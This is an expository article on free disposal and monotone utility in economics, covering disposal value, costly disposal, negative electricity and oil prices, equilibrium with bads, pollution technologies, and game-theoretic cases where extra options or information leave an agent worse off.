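# Free disposal and monotone utility: when more resources make an agent worse off

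## What free disposal and monotone utility mean

In economics and game theory, free disposal is the ability to discard any amount of a resource at no cost. A utility function is monotone if it never falls when the agent holds more of some resource and no less of any other. An agent with free disposal can discard any extra resources and return to what it had before, so the extra should never make it worse off. Economists and game theorists usually have this argument in mind when they assume that more is at least as good as less.

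Yet more resources do leave some agents worse off. A new road can lengthen every driver's trip (Braess's paradox), and a trader with a bigger harvest can end up poorer because the price fell. These cases are consistent with the argument because they fall outside its conditions, which are easy to miss when the argument is stated in one sentence.

### Bundles, endowments and equilibria

A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, work with two goods, so a bundle is a pair of nonnegative numbers. They count many things as goods, including potatoes, money, leisure time, and the attention someone gives to each of two projects. For two bundles x and y, x ≤ y means that x contains no more of any good than y does.

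A utility function u assigns numbers to an agent's options so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the agent likes x at least as much as y. The numbers represent only this ranking. *Lecture 8*, a set of University of Wisconsin notes on preferences, warns students against thinking of utility as an amount of happiness that a brain probe could measure. The model assumes only that people behave as if they were maximizing the function.

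An agent's endowment is what it owns before any trade or play begins. In an equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The market version, competitive equilibrium, is a set of prices at which every trader buys the best bundle it can afford and supply meets demand. *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954) gave general conditions under which such prices exist. Each trader in the model treats prices as fixed, although everyone's choices together determine them.

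An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could help one agent without hurting another. Competitive equilibria are efficient under suitable assumptions, but efficiency only compares outcomes that are possible with the same resources. It does not guarantee that any particular agent gains when resources grow.

### How much better is more?

Preferences are weakly monotone if x ≥ y implies u(x) ≥ u(y), so having more is never worse. They are strictly monotone if more of any one good, with no less of the others, is always better. Osborne and Rubinstein describe someone who wants equal numbers of left and right shoes, with utility equal to the smaller of the two quantities, min{x₁, x₂}. A spare left shoe neither helps nor hurts, so these preferences are weakly but not strictly monotone. Their "ideal bundle" consumer ranks bundles by how close they are to a target, so each unit past the target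 makes her worse off, and her preferences are not monotone in either sense.

Textbooks differ on what "monotone" means without a qualifier. Osborne and Rubinstein require the weak condition and also that more of every good is strictly better. Border, in *Technical Results on Regular Preferences and Demand*, requires only the second condition, then proves that the weak condition follows if preferences satisfy a mild continuity requirement.

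Much of consumer theory needs only a weaker condition, local non-satiation. Preferences are locally non-satiated if, arbitrarily close to any bundle, there is another that the agent strictly prefers. The better bundle need not be a bigger one. For example, the utility function u = x₁ − x₂ satisfies the condition because a little more of good 1 is always better, even though more of good 2 lowers utility. Border proves that preferences are locally non-satiated if more of every good is strictly better, and the example shows that the converse is false. Economists like the condition because it implies that a consumer spends all its income. If money were left over, the consumer could afford a slightly better bundle nearby.

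### Three uses of the phrase "free disposal"

In the sense used here, free disposal means that a single agent may discard any part of what it holds. *Free Disposal* (Bergstrom 2018) illustrates its absence with the egg shop in *Through the Looking-Glass*. The Sheep sells one egg for fivepence farthing and two for twopence, on condition that the buyer eats both. Alice buys one because the eggs might not be nice. The second egg effectively has a price of minus threepence farthing. If Alice could throw an egg away, she would buy two and eat one or none.

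The term "free disposal" also applies to production. A production plan lists inputs as negative numbers and outputs as positive ones, so a bakery that turns 2 kilos of flour into 3 loaves has the plan (−2, 3). Free disposal means that if a plan y is feasible and y′ ≤ y, then y′ is feasible too. The bakery could use 4 kilos to make the same 3 loaves, (−4, 3), or bake 3 loaves and throw 2 away, (−2, 1). *Brief Notes on the Arrow–Debreu–McKenzie Model of an Economy* (Border, 2000) lists free disposal among the conditions on technology, separately from the conditions on preferences.

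In a market, free disposal means that trade can settle with goods left unsold at a price of zero. Arrow and Debreu write z for the vector of excess demand, which is demand minus supply for each good, and p for the vector of prices. They require z ≤ 0 and p·z = 0. Prices can't be negative, so each good's price times its excess demand is at most zero. These products sum to zero, so each one must be zero, and any good in surplus must have a price of zero. Arrow and Debreu call this the classical case of a free good.

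The production and market uses are closely related. Florenzano (2007), in *General equilibrium*, distinguishes a strict equilibrium, where supply equals demand exactly, from a free-disposal equilibrium, where a surplus may remain at a price of zero. A free-disposal equilibrium is the same as a strict equilibrium of an economy with one extra, imaginary firm that can take in any quantity of anything and produce nothing. If a good had a negative price, that firm could earn unlimited profit by taking in more of it, so no price can be negative in equilibrium. Bergstrom points out that a consumer can dispose of the surplus instead, provided the good is harmless to that consumer and the consumer still wants something else.

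A related idea in cooperative game theory is the disposal of utility itself, which Salamanca Lugo discusses in *A Note on the Free Disposal Assumption and the Egalitarian Solutions*. Players dispose of utility when, for example, they burn some of the money an agreement brought them. Even if every good is disposable, utility may not be, because the need to keep players with private information honest can put some lower payoffs out of reach.

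### Why disposal value never falls

Let u be any utility function at all, monotone or not. The disposal value of a holding x is the best utility reachable from it when the agent may throw any part of it away:

V(x) = max{u(y) : 0 ≤ y ≤ x}.

The maximum exists if, for example, u is continuous. The theorem is that V never falls as x grows.

To prove it, take two holdings with x ≤ x′, and let y\* be the best bundle the agent can reach from x, so that u(y\*) = V(x). Since y\* ≤ x ≤ x′, the agent can also reach y\* from x′. The best bundle reachable from x′ is therefore at least as good as y\*, so V(x′) ≥ u(y\*) = V(x).

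For example, the utility function u(x) = 10x − x² for a single good rises until x = 5, where it reaches 25, and then declines.

| Holding x | u(x), keeping everything | V(x), discarding freely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 16 | 25 |
| 10 | 0 | 25 |
| 12 | −24 | 25 |

Beyond 5 units, the agent keeps five, discards the rest and stays at a utility of 25, so V is flat there. Free disposal stops the surplus from lowering V, but it doesn't make the surplus useful. The theorem guarantees only weak monotonicity. Strict monotonicity and local non-satiation are separate assumptions about tastes, and V in this example satisfies neither.

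V is also the smallest monotone function that is at least u everywhere, so free disposal raises utility only as much as is needed to make it monotone. To see why, suppose w is monotone and w ≥ u everywhere. Then w(x) ≥ w(y) ≥ u(y) for every y ≤ x, and taking the best such y gives w(x) ≥ V(x).

The same reasoning applies to indivisible items, such as houses or paintings. For a set S of items, define v̂(S) as the maximum of v(T) over all subsets T of S. Every subset of S is also a subset of any set that contains S, so v̂ never falls as items are added. Yang (2012), in *Free disposal, monotonicity and equilibrium*, calls this function the monotonic cover. One agent in the paper values three objects a, b and c together at 6, a alone at 5, c alone at 1, and every other combination at 0. If this agent has only a and receives b, its utility falls from 5 to 0. The monotonic cover assigns {a, b} a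 value of 5, because the agent can discard b.

Researchers still use this kind of trimming. *Single-Sample Prophet Inequalities* (2026), a paper on algorithms that must allocate items before all the demand is known, lets an algorithm hand out more than the supply. It then scores the allocation by its "free-disposal value", the most the allocation can be worth after it is trimmed to fit the supply.

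### Disposal can make or break an equilibrium

Yang puts the agent just described into a market with a second agent, who values {a, b} at 7, either a or b alone at 5, and everything else at 0. Without disposal, all three objects must go to someone, and this market has no competitive equilibrium. An equilibrium would have to maximize total utility, which means giving c to the first agent and both a and b to the second, for a total of 8. The second agent loses only 2 by giving up either object, so a and b can cost at most 2 each, or 4 together. But the first agent would gain 5 by adding both to c, so they would also have to cost at least 5 together, which is impossible.

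Allowing free disposal creates an equilibrium, with prices of 4 for a, 4 for b and 0 for c. The first agent takes a and c and throws c away, and the second takes b.

In another of Yang's examples, free disposal has the opposite effect. An undesirable fourth object has an equilibrium price of −5, so whoever accepts it is paid 5. If every agent can discard objects freely, they would all accept it and keep the 5. That equilibrium then disappears, and the market has no other. Yang also proves that giving free disposal to a single agent has the same effect on whether an equilibrium exists as giving it to all of them. Roughly, this is because one agent can take and discard everyone's unwanted objects.

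### Why the two notions are not equivalent

Monotone utility and free disposal are often described as equivalent, and some of the literature uses one as a name for the other. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, which studies auctions where bidders compete for sets of items, lists "free disposal" as a condition on bidders' valuations and explains it as items having non-negative value. This shorthand is harmless because, if a bidder can discard items, the auctioneer may as well work with v̂, which is monotone.

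Free disposal and monotone utility are different properties. Free disposal means an agent can discard resources it doesn't want, while monotone utility means that consuming more never makes it worse off. Free disposal makes V, the highest utility the agent can reach with its resources, monotone, but it doesn't change u, the agent's utility from consumption. An agent whose utility peaks at 5 units still dislikes consuming a sixth. Utility can also be monotone without free disposal. A saver whose money is in a locked pension fund can't discard any of it, but still prefers a larger fund to a smaller one.

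Yang observes that a utility function is monotone exactly when it equals its monotonic cover, so the option to discard never benefits an agent exactly when its preferences are already monotone. Bergstrom's 1976 paper *How to Discard Free Disposability* also separates free disposal from monotone utility, and proves that competitive equilibrium exists without assuming either.

### What the proof takes for granted

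The proof is only a few lines long, but reading V(x) as the agent's actual welfare takes four conditions.

1. Discarding costs nothing. Otherwise the agent reaches y\* only after paying to shed the surplus, and a bigger surplus may cost more to shed.
2. The agent controls what it discards. If a contract, a law or another person decides, then some of the bundles below x are not really available. The Sheep's rule about eating both eggs is a violation of this kind.
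3. The agent chooses well, by the same utility that measures its welfare. V is a maximum, and nothing in the mathematics ensures that a real agent finds it.
4. Nothing else changes when the agent's holding grows. The proof uses one function u for both x and x′.

The last condition contains the most unstated assumptions. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* states one of them under the heading "no externalities": a bidder's value depends on the items it wins and not on who gets the rest. Florenzano's model relaxes this and lets a consumer's preferences depend on what others consume, for instance through imitation. Other people's behaviour can also change, as in Braess's paradox, where the new road changes the routes that other drivers take. No single driver can undo that by ignoring the road.

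### Utility of a holding, equilibrium utility and realised welfare

Readers can easily confuse u(x), V(x) and equilibrium utility. The theorem is about the utility one agent gets from a fixed pile of goods, which is u(x) without a bin and V(x) with one. Equilibrium utility is what the agent ends up with once all agents have responded to who holds what. It depends on everyone's endowments and, since an economy can have several equilibria, may also depend on which one comes about.

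A trader's budget shows where the argument can fail. With endowment ω and prices p, a trader can afford any bundle x with p·x ≤ p·ω. If prices are fixed and nonnegative, a larger ω is worth at least as much, so every bundle that was affordable still is, and the trader cannot be worse off. This is the disposal proof with the budget in place of the pile. But if the larger endowment changes the prices, the new set of affordable bundles may not contain the old one, and the proof fails. Arrow and Debreu built their model around the fact that, in markets, some agents' choices determine which choices are open to others.

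Realised welfare is how well things go for the agent, given what it actually does with its holding. Suppose the peaked utility function again, now measuring welfare, applies to someone who holds 8 units and has a bin at hand. If this person keeps everything, their welfare is 16, whereas a holding of 5 would have given 25. The extra units have made them worse off, even though disposal was free and nobody else was involved.

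An economist needs evidence about welfare other than the agent's choices to detect this loss. If the agent keeps 8 units when 5 were available, a utility function that fits the choice will rank 8 at least as high as 5.

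## Why more is assumed to be no worse, and where discarding is costly

Someone who receives more of a good than they want can usually throw the surplus away, keep it for later, sell it, or give it to somebody who wants it. The argument for monotone utility needs only the first option, because when discarding is free, the disposal value of a holding never falls as the holding grows. The other options make the assumption believable for things nobody would throw away, such as a spare house or a warehouse of wheat.

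Money is the easiest case, because a consumer who wants nothing more can leave the extra in the bank.

Some ways of dealing with a surplus are more dependable than others. Storage takes room, a sale needs a buyer, and a gift needs a recipient who doesn't mind having the thing. These options also tend to fail at the same time. Gardeners with too many courgettes in August find that their neighbours have too many as well, so they can only compost the extra.

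### What "self-interested" leaves out

The usual argument concerns an agent who cares only about its own holding. People often care about others' holdings too, and economists have a standard formula for one version of this. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), describe a person who dislikes inequality. With two people and money payoffs x₁ and x₂, the first person's utility is

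U₁ = x₁ − α·max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β·max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

The number α measures how much the person minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α.

If a person who is already ahead gains one more unit, their own payoff rises by 1, but the wider gap lowers their utility by β. The net gain is 1 − β, which is positive as long as β < 1. A person who is behind gains 1 + α, because the extra unit also narrows the gap. So even someone who dislikes inequality prefers more money to less, provided the other person's payoff stays the same.

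With β above 1, a person who is already ahead would lose utility from receiving more. If β is 1.5 and this person has 10 while the other has 6, their utility is 10 − 6 = 4, and one more unit lowers it to 3.5. With free disposal they could avoid this loss, since discarding four units of the original 10 would make the payoffs equal and raise their utility to 6. Fehr and Schmidt exclude such cases because they find it implausible that anyone would throw away a dollar just to reduce their own lead.

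The formula does allow more resources to make a person worse off when the other person's payoff grows as well. Suppose α = 0.8 and the payoffs are 5 and 10, so the first person's utility is 5 − 4 = 1. If a windfall gives the first person 1 and the other person 5, the payoffs become 6 and 15, and the first person's utility falls to 6 − 7.2 = −1.2. Discarding the extra unit would lower it further, to −3. The first person's utility still increases with their own money, but they are harmed by the other person's gain, which they cannot discard. Assuming that people are self-interested rules out such harm.

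### What the assumption buys

Free disposal appeals to theorists mainly because it keeps prices from going below zero. If a price were negative, buyers who could leave the good unused would be paid for every unit they took, so they would always want more. Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Existence of Equilibria in Large Competitive Markets with Bads* that free disposal in consumption is incompatible with negative equilibrium prices.

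The imaginary firm that takes in anything and produces nothing has the same effect, but a real one would need remarkable technology. Bergstrom requires that the firm dispose of any amount of the good without using other inputs or producing anything else, noxious or not. A landfill meets neither condition, because it uses land and trucks and it leaks.

Non-negative prices also make it easier to prove that an equilibrium exists. The classical proof uses a rule that takes a list of prices, calculates the excess demand at those prices, and returns the prices at which that excess demand would be most expensive. A list that the rule can return unchanged is an equilibrium. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a list if the rule is well behaved and the set of possible price lists is closed, bounded and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Ahumada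 (2024), in *The Role of the Assumptions for the Existence of a General Equilibrium*, uses the set of non-negative prices that add up to 1, which has all these properties and is a line segment when there are two goods.

This set doesn't work if prices can be negative, because they can then add up to zero. Theorists have to scale them differently, for example by requiring their absolute values to add up to 1. With two goods, that gives the outline of a diamond around the origin. The outline is not convex, and a rule that sends each point to the one directly opposite moves every point. Free disposal also makes the proof easier because it allows a surplus to remain.

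Free disposal simplifies bidding in combinatorial auctions, where bidders name prices for packages of items. A bidder who wants one particular licence out of ten could get it in any of 512 different packages. If extra licences might be a burden, the auctioneer needs to know what the bidder would pay for each of these packages. With free disposal, one bid is enough, because the auctioneer can treat a bid of 10 for the licence as a bid of at least 10 for every package that contains it.

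For example, a regulator might sell two mobile-phone licences, A and B, each with a duty to build a network in a remote region. A company values either licence at 10 but the pair at only 8, because the second build-out costs more than the second licence brings in. If the company can hand back a licence along with its duties, the pair is worth 10 to it, and a bid of 10 for either one fully describes its values. If it can't, the second licence is worth −2, and the company needs a separate bid of 8 for the pair. An auctioneer who assumed free disposal and sold it both for 10 would leave it with a loss of 2.

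Between these extremes, the regulator might accept the licence back but charge a fine f. The pair is then worth 8 or 10 − f, whichever is larger. A fine of 1 makes the pair worth 9, and at a fine of 2 or more the company gains nothing by returning the licence.

### When discarding has a cost

The same calculation works for any good that costs something to shed. Suppose removing each unwanted unit costs c, and measure utility in money. The best the agent can do with a holding x is then

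V_c(x) = max{u(y) − c·(x − y) : 0 ≤ y ≤ x},

which is the ordinary disposal value when c = 0. Take the peaked utility function from before, u(x) = 10x − x², and a removal cost of 2 per unit.

| Holding | Keeping everything | Removal costs 2 a unit | Free disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| 8 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 0 | 16 | 25 |
| 12 | −24 | 12 | 25 |

The agent keeps the sixth unit, which lowers its utility by 1, because removing it would lower utility by 2. Beyond six units, it removes each additional unit and loses 2 in utility each time.

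An extra unit also cannot hurt the agent by more than the removal cost c, because the agent can pay to have it taken away and carry on as before. Free disposal can therefore be a good approximation even when it is not strictly true. If shedding a surplus costs a few cents, a model that ignores the cost will be wrong by at most a few cents. The assumption causes large errors only where removal is expensive or impossible.

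Household waste is a mild case, since a family pays only a little for bags or collection. Derelict buildings are a more serious one. A bare plot might be worth 100,000, while the same plot with a condemned factory on it is worth 70,000 if demolition costs 30,000. Owning the factory as well as the land therefore leaves the owner 30,000 worse off. Nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms pose the same problem on a larger scale, and their owners have a legal duty to dismantle them.

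A chore is an obligation, so the person who has one can't simply drop it. They can do it or pay someone else to, and the going wage for the job serves as c. Economists sometimes treat the leisure a chore uses up as the good, so that an extra hour of cleaning is an hour less of free time and utility is monotone in free time. The person given the chore is still worse off, because they have lost free time, and the free-disposal argument doesn't apply to losses.

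Anderson and colleagues allow a commodity to be a bad for one consumer even if another wants it. For example, a gardener may gladly collect manure that a stable would otherwise pay to remove. A later section covers how to divide bads among people who would all rather not have them.

### Prices below zero

Ahumada points out that a negative price for a good is a positive price for disposing of it. Electricity markets now routinely have negative prices. Generators have to match consumption from moment to moment, and storage is still scarce relative to output, so a large surplus can't simply be stored.

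Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), recorded negative wholesale prices in 573 hours of 2025, about 6.5% of the year, up from 457 hours in 2024. France had 513 such hours in 2025 and 407 in the first half of 2026, up from 363 in the first half of 2025, according to the grid operator RTE (2026). The steepest rise was in Spain, where Gilliver (2026), citing the analytics firm Montel, reports 397 negative hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 48 a year earlier.

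Electricity prices usually turn negative when generation is high and inflexible and demand is low, typically on summer weekends and public holidays, according to *Record high for solar generation in each quarter* (2026) from SMARD, the German regulator's data platform. On 1 May 2026, skies were almost cloudless across Europe and most countries had a public holiday. The German price fell to −€500 per megawatt-hour that day, according to SMARD's *Slight increase in generation and consumption* (2026), and the French price fell to −€498.70.

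Generators pay to get rid of surplus power mainly because inflexible plants are expensive to shut down and restart. Suppose a 500-megawatt plant costs €20 per megawatt-hour to run and €60,000 to restart, and a surplus lasts three hours. Shutting down would save €30,000 in running costs but add the €60,000 restart cost. The owner therefore does better to keep running as long as disposing of the 1,500 megawatt-hours costs less than €30,000, which is true until the price drops below −€20 per megawatt-hour. A wind farm can stop its turbines at almost no cost, but if it receives a subsidy of €60 for every megawatt-hour it feeds in, it has a reason to keep going until the price reaches −€60.

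Solar power could in principle be disposed of freely, since disconnecting a panel wastes only sunlight. But disconnecting it requires a switch, someone with authority to use it, and a contract that doesn't reward the owner for leaving the panel on. The German grid operator Amprion reports in its *Market Report 2026* (2026) that grid operators and the companies that sell solar power for its producers made progress in 2025 on turning down solar plants when prices are negative, which has eased the problem.

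The German figures for the second quarter of 2026 fit this. SMARD counts 1,006 quarter-hours with negative prices, down from 1,380 a year earlier, despite record solar output. Onshore wind output fell by 12%, so better switches can't explain the whole drop. The lowest price was also twice as far below zero as a year before, which suggests that the worst surpluses can become more expensive to clear even as surpluses become rarer.

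*Key developments in EU electricity and gas markets* (2026), from the EU energy regulators' agency ACER, puts the average gap between the day's highest and lowest electricity prices in 2025 at about five times its 2020 level. It recommends more storage, more demand that can shift to sunny hours, and stronger connections between countries. Each of these makes it cheaper to dispose of a surplus by moving it to another time or place.

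On 20 April 2020, the day before it expired, the American benchmark oil futures contract for May delivery settled at −$37.63 a barrel. The pandemic had cut demand for fuel sharply, and the storage tanks at Cushing, Oklahoma, where the contract required delivery, were close to full or already leased. Traders who still held the contract and had nowhere to put 1,000 barrels for each one paid others to take it. Oil itself still had value, since the contract for June delivery settled at about $20, but the duty to accept it at Cushing within a few weeks had become a burden.

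A call option on the same oil could not have had a negative price, because its holder has the right to buy the oil but can let the option lapse. The contract therefore allows free disposal. The holder of a futures contract must buy the oil unless they find someone else to take on the obligation.

### Equilibrium without free disposal

General equilibrium theory can handle bads. Lionel McKenzie's *On the Existence of General Equilibrium for a Competitive Market* (1959) was among the first papers to do without the usual assumption of free disposal. Hart and Kuhn gave another proof in *A Proof of the Existence of Equilibrium without the Free Disposal Assumption* (1975), and *How to Discard Free Disposability* (1976) added no new assumption to replace the ones it dropped.

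The proof avoids the non-convex set of prices by allowing every price list p whose length |p| is at most 1, with prices of either sign. These lists form a solid ball, which is closed, bounded and convex, so Kakutani's theorem applies again. Lists of length less than 1 have no economic meaning, so the proof compensates by giving consumers imaginary extra income totalling 1 − |p|, which is zero when the length is exactly 1.

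Let z be the excess demand at a fixed point of the same rule as before. If z were not zero, the price list p that made it most expensive would have length 1, and p·z would be positive. But at length 1 there is no imaginary income, so consumers cannot spend more than their endowments are worth, and p·z cannot be positive. Hence z = 0, and every market clears exactly. Consumers who always want something more spend all their income, so the imaginary income must also be zero, and the equilibrium is genuine.

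Repullo (1987), in *The Existence of Equilibrium without Free Disposal*, applied Bergstrom's procedure to economies where trading is costly. Markets with infinitely many small traders proved harder. Anderson and colleagues describe an example by Hara (2005) that has no equilibrium, even with only two commodities, a good and a bad. Each consumer has a number ω between 0 and 1, starts with 2 units of the good and 1 of the bad, and has utility x₁ − ω·x₂², where x₁ is the amount of the good and x₂ the amount of the bad. Consumers with a small ω hardly mind the bad.

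If the market pays q for each unit of the bad a consumer accepts, consumer ω accepts units until the disutility of the last one equals the benefit of the payment, which happens at x₂ = q/(2ω). For any positive q, this quantity grows so fast as ω approaches zero that the total over all consumers is infinite. If q is zero, nobody accepts any. No price therefore leads consumers to accept exactly the one unit per head that the economy has to place.

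In a finite version with 100 consumers, whose ω values are evenly spaced from 0.01 to 1, an equilibrium exists and the most tolerant consumer takes about 19 units of the bad. With a million consumers, the most tolerant one takes roughly 69,000. In the limit, a negligible fraction of the population absorbs nearly all of it, which is physically absurd if the bad is garbage.

One response is to restrict preferences. Yamazaki's *On a Problem of Proving the Existence of an Equilibrium* proves that an equilibrium exists with negative prices, provided almost everyone agrees on which commodities are desirable without limit. Anderson and colleagues instead restrict how much each consumer can take. Someone with land can accept garbage in return for payment, but only as much as the land will hold. With that kind of limit, their theorem gives an equilibrium for large markets that combine bads, production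 and harmful side effects.

They also ask whether anyone should want an equilibrium without free disposal. They give a short proof that if people affect each other only through trade and preferences are locally non-satiated, every free-disposal equilibrium with non-negative prices is Pareto efficient, even when some commodities are bads. That is, no other feasible allocation would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

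- The person who gains must have been unable to afford the new bundle, or they would have bought it.
- Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least their income. If it cost less, a slightly better bundle nearby would have been affordable too.
- Together, then, the new bundles cost more than everything the economy has available.
- But a feasible allocation uses no more than what is available, and at non-negative prices it can't cost more. The supposed improvement is therefore impossible.

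In Hara's example, people should therefore throw the bad away at a price of zero. Forcing them to trade it wastes utility. Discarding it would end the payments that tolerant consumers receive for accepting it, but with suitable transfers everyone could keep the same amount of the good and hold none of the bad, which would make them all better off.

The conclusion reverses when throwing things away harms other people. A coal plant that vents carbon dioxide disposes of it for free, and everyone else bears the consequences. A negative price for the gas gives the plant a reason to emit less and other firms a reason to capture it. To sustain a negative price, Anderson and colleagues have to rule out free disposal in the market, where goods could go unsold; in a firm's production, where by-products could go unaccounted for; and in the home, where a buyer could collect payment for a bad and then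 dump it. Their main result requires that someone absorb or neutralise every by-product, so emissions are zero. This is stricter than any real climate policy, but an extension allows emissions up to a cap that a regulator sets.

### Pollution that comes with the product

Free disposal in production can imply that chemically impossible plans are feasible. A production plan can list quantities of carbon dioxide, coal and electricity, in that order, with inputs negative. If a plant can carry out (1, −1, 1), free disposal implies that it can also carry out (0, −1, 1), which yields the same electricity from the same coal with no carbon dioxide.

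Economists who measure the efficiency of polluting firms therefore often replace free disposal with a weaker condition, weak disposability, which *Bad Outputs* (Murty and Russell, 2017) traces to a 1986 paper by Färe, Grosskopf, Lovell and Pasurka. Let x be the inputs, y the useful output and z the pollution. Weak disposability means that if (x, y, z) is feasible, then so is (x, λy, λz) for every λ between 0 and 1. A plant that makes 100 megawatt-hours and 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide can cut back to 50 megawatt-hours and 40 tonnes, but it can't cut emissions to 40 tonnes and still make 100 megawatt-hours. A companion condition, null-jointness, means that zero pollution is possible only with zero output. The useful output remains freely disposable, so the plant can still waste electricity.

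In *Nonparametric Production Technologies with Weakly Disposable Inputs*, Mehdiloozad and Podinovski define an analogous condition for inputs, weak input disposability, under which a firm can keep the same output when all its inputs grow in the same proportion. Under this condition, doubling both the water and the land on a farm can't reduce the harvest, but doubling the water alone might, by flooding the field. Researchers use the difference between the weak and strong versions to estimate how much output a firm loses by having too much of one input relative to the others.

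Murty and Russell think weak disposability solves only part of the problem. These models still let firms add any input freely, so a plant could burn more and more coal with no extra pollution. Null-jointness also fails once a firm can clean up after itself, since a good enough scrubber could in theory remove all the emissions while the plant keeps producing. The older alternative, which treats pollution as an input, has the even odder implication that burning more coal goes with lower emissions when output is held fixed.

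They propose describing a polluting plant with two sets of constraints, both of which a feasible plan must satisfy. The first covers what engineers can make from the inputs, and ordinary free disposal applies to it. The second sets the minimum quantity of smoke, which depends on how much coal the plant burns and how much cleaning it pays for. Cleaning uses labour and equipment that could otherwise make electricity, so an unregulated plant that maximises profit does none.

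## How extra options or wealth can hurt when rivals respond

The free-disposal proof assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. When other people know what an agent has and adjust to it, having more can leave the agent worse off, even if everything the agent has is useful.

### A better move with a worse result

Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time, and both know the payoffs. At first Row has only one move, T. Column can play L, which gives Row 3 and Column 2, or R, which gives Row 0 and Column 1. Column prefers 2 to 1 and plays L, so Row gets 3.

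Now Row gains a second move, B. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays T | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays B | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

B is better for Row whatever Column does, since it gives Row 4 instead of 3 against L and 1 instead of 0 against R. Column can work this out, and R is Column's better reply to B. The only equilibrium is therefore B against R, so Row's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and Column's falls from 2 to 1.

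Row can't repair this by promising to play T. If Column believed the promise and played L, Row would earn 4 by breaking it.

If Column doesn't know about B, Column still plays L and Row gets 4. More generally, suppose Column thinks Row has B with probability q. Then L gives Column 2(1 − q) on average and R always gives 1, so Column plays L when q is below ½ and R when it is above.

| | Column thinks B unlikely | Column thinks B likely |
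|---|---|---|
| Row lacks B | 3 | 0 |
| Row has B | 4 | 1 |

Having B adds 1 to Row's payoff whatever Column believes. It harms Row only by changing Column's belief, which lowers Row's payoff by 3. If Row lacks B but Column suspects Row has it, Row gets 0, the worst outcome in the game.

This kind of harm can occur only when the players have some common interest. In a two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, a player's equilibrium utility equals the most that player can guarantee against any opponent, and an extra move cannot lower that guarantee. Row loses here because L was good for both players and B gives Column a reason to stop playing it.

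### Giving up options on purpose

If Row could destroy B in front of Column before play began, Column would go back to L and Row would get 3 again. The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of move famous. He argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, that in bargaining "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

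His main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay only $16,000. Refusing to pay more isn't convincing, because the seller knows the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, the buyer gets his price without paying the penalty.

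Schelling applies the same reasoning to wealth and strength. He points out that a government too weak to collect its taxes may receive foreign aid that donors would refuse to a government in control of its own resources. Greater capacity would remove the donors' reason to help. Likewise, union officials may stir up their members before wage talks to show management that the officials couldn't accept a low offer.

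A commitment works only if the other side can see it and nobody can undo it. Schelling notes that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party would probably agree, because otherwise the house sells for $16,000 and the bet pays nothing.

Destroying money can also serve as a commitment, or at least as a signal of one. *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (2020), a paper on computer networks that anyone may join, uses the example of two friends choosing where to have lunch. Suppose Ann and Ben each get 3 for meeting at their own favourite place, 1 for meeting at the other's favourite and −1 for ending up apart. Ann burns 1 in front of Ben. If she then went to Ben's favourite place, she would get at most 0. Without burning, she could have expected at least ⅓ whatever she believed about Ben's plans, so burning makes sense only if she is going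 to her own favourite. Ben concludes that he should meet her there, and Ann ends up with 2 instead of the 1 she would have had by meeting Ben at his favourite.

Ben can also learn from Ann's decision not to burn money. If he knows that burning would have earned her 2 and sees her keep her money, he can infer that she expects more than 2, which she can get only at her favourite place. Ben goes there, and Ann gets 3 without burning anything. Real friends probably would not reason this far, but the example matters later because Ben responds to what Ann could have done as well as to what she has left.

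Committing resources in advance doesn't help every player. In a General Lotto game, two sides divide their forces among several battlefields, and the side with the larger force on a battlefield wins it. *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (2021) studies a version in which one side can publicly and irrevocably place forces before the fighting starts, so an opponent who wants that battlefield has to match them. The stronger side can sometimes gain by doing this, but the weaker side never can. *When showing your hand pays off* (2020) also finds that the weaker side never gains in the closely related Colonel Blotto game when there are two players. With three players it sometimes gains, because a teammate can distract the opponent.

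### Information as an extra resource

Information is a resource that its owner seems free to ignore. The free-disposal argument applies directly to someone deciding alone, who can act as if they had never learned the news. David Blackwell proved the precise version in the 1950s, showing that adding noise to a signal never raises the expected utility of a single decision-maker who uses it optimally.

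Extra information and extra options are formally the same thing in a game. A player with two moves has two strategies, but a player who first learns whether it is raining has four, because they can choose a move for each case. Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proves the converse, that any enlargement of a player's set of strategies can be represented as an increase in what the player knows. So information can hurt a player in the same way that B hurts Row.

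Extra information can hurt a firm when its rival knows about it and responds. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two firms that sell the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Now suppose the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, and the first firm knows this. The first firm makes 6 units, the second's best response is to make 3, and the price falls to 3. The first firm then earns 18, and the second earns 9 instead of 16.

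The second firm would like to commit to making 4 units as before, whatever it sees. But once the first firm has made 6, making 4 would earn the second firm only 8, so its threat to ignore the information isn't credible. If the second firm watched in secret, the first firm would still make 4 units, and the second would earn 16 as before.

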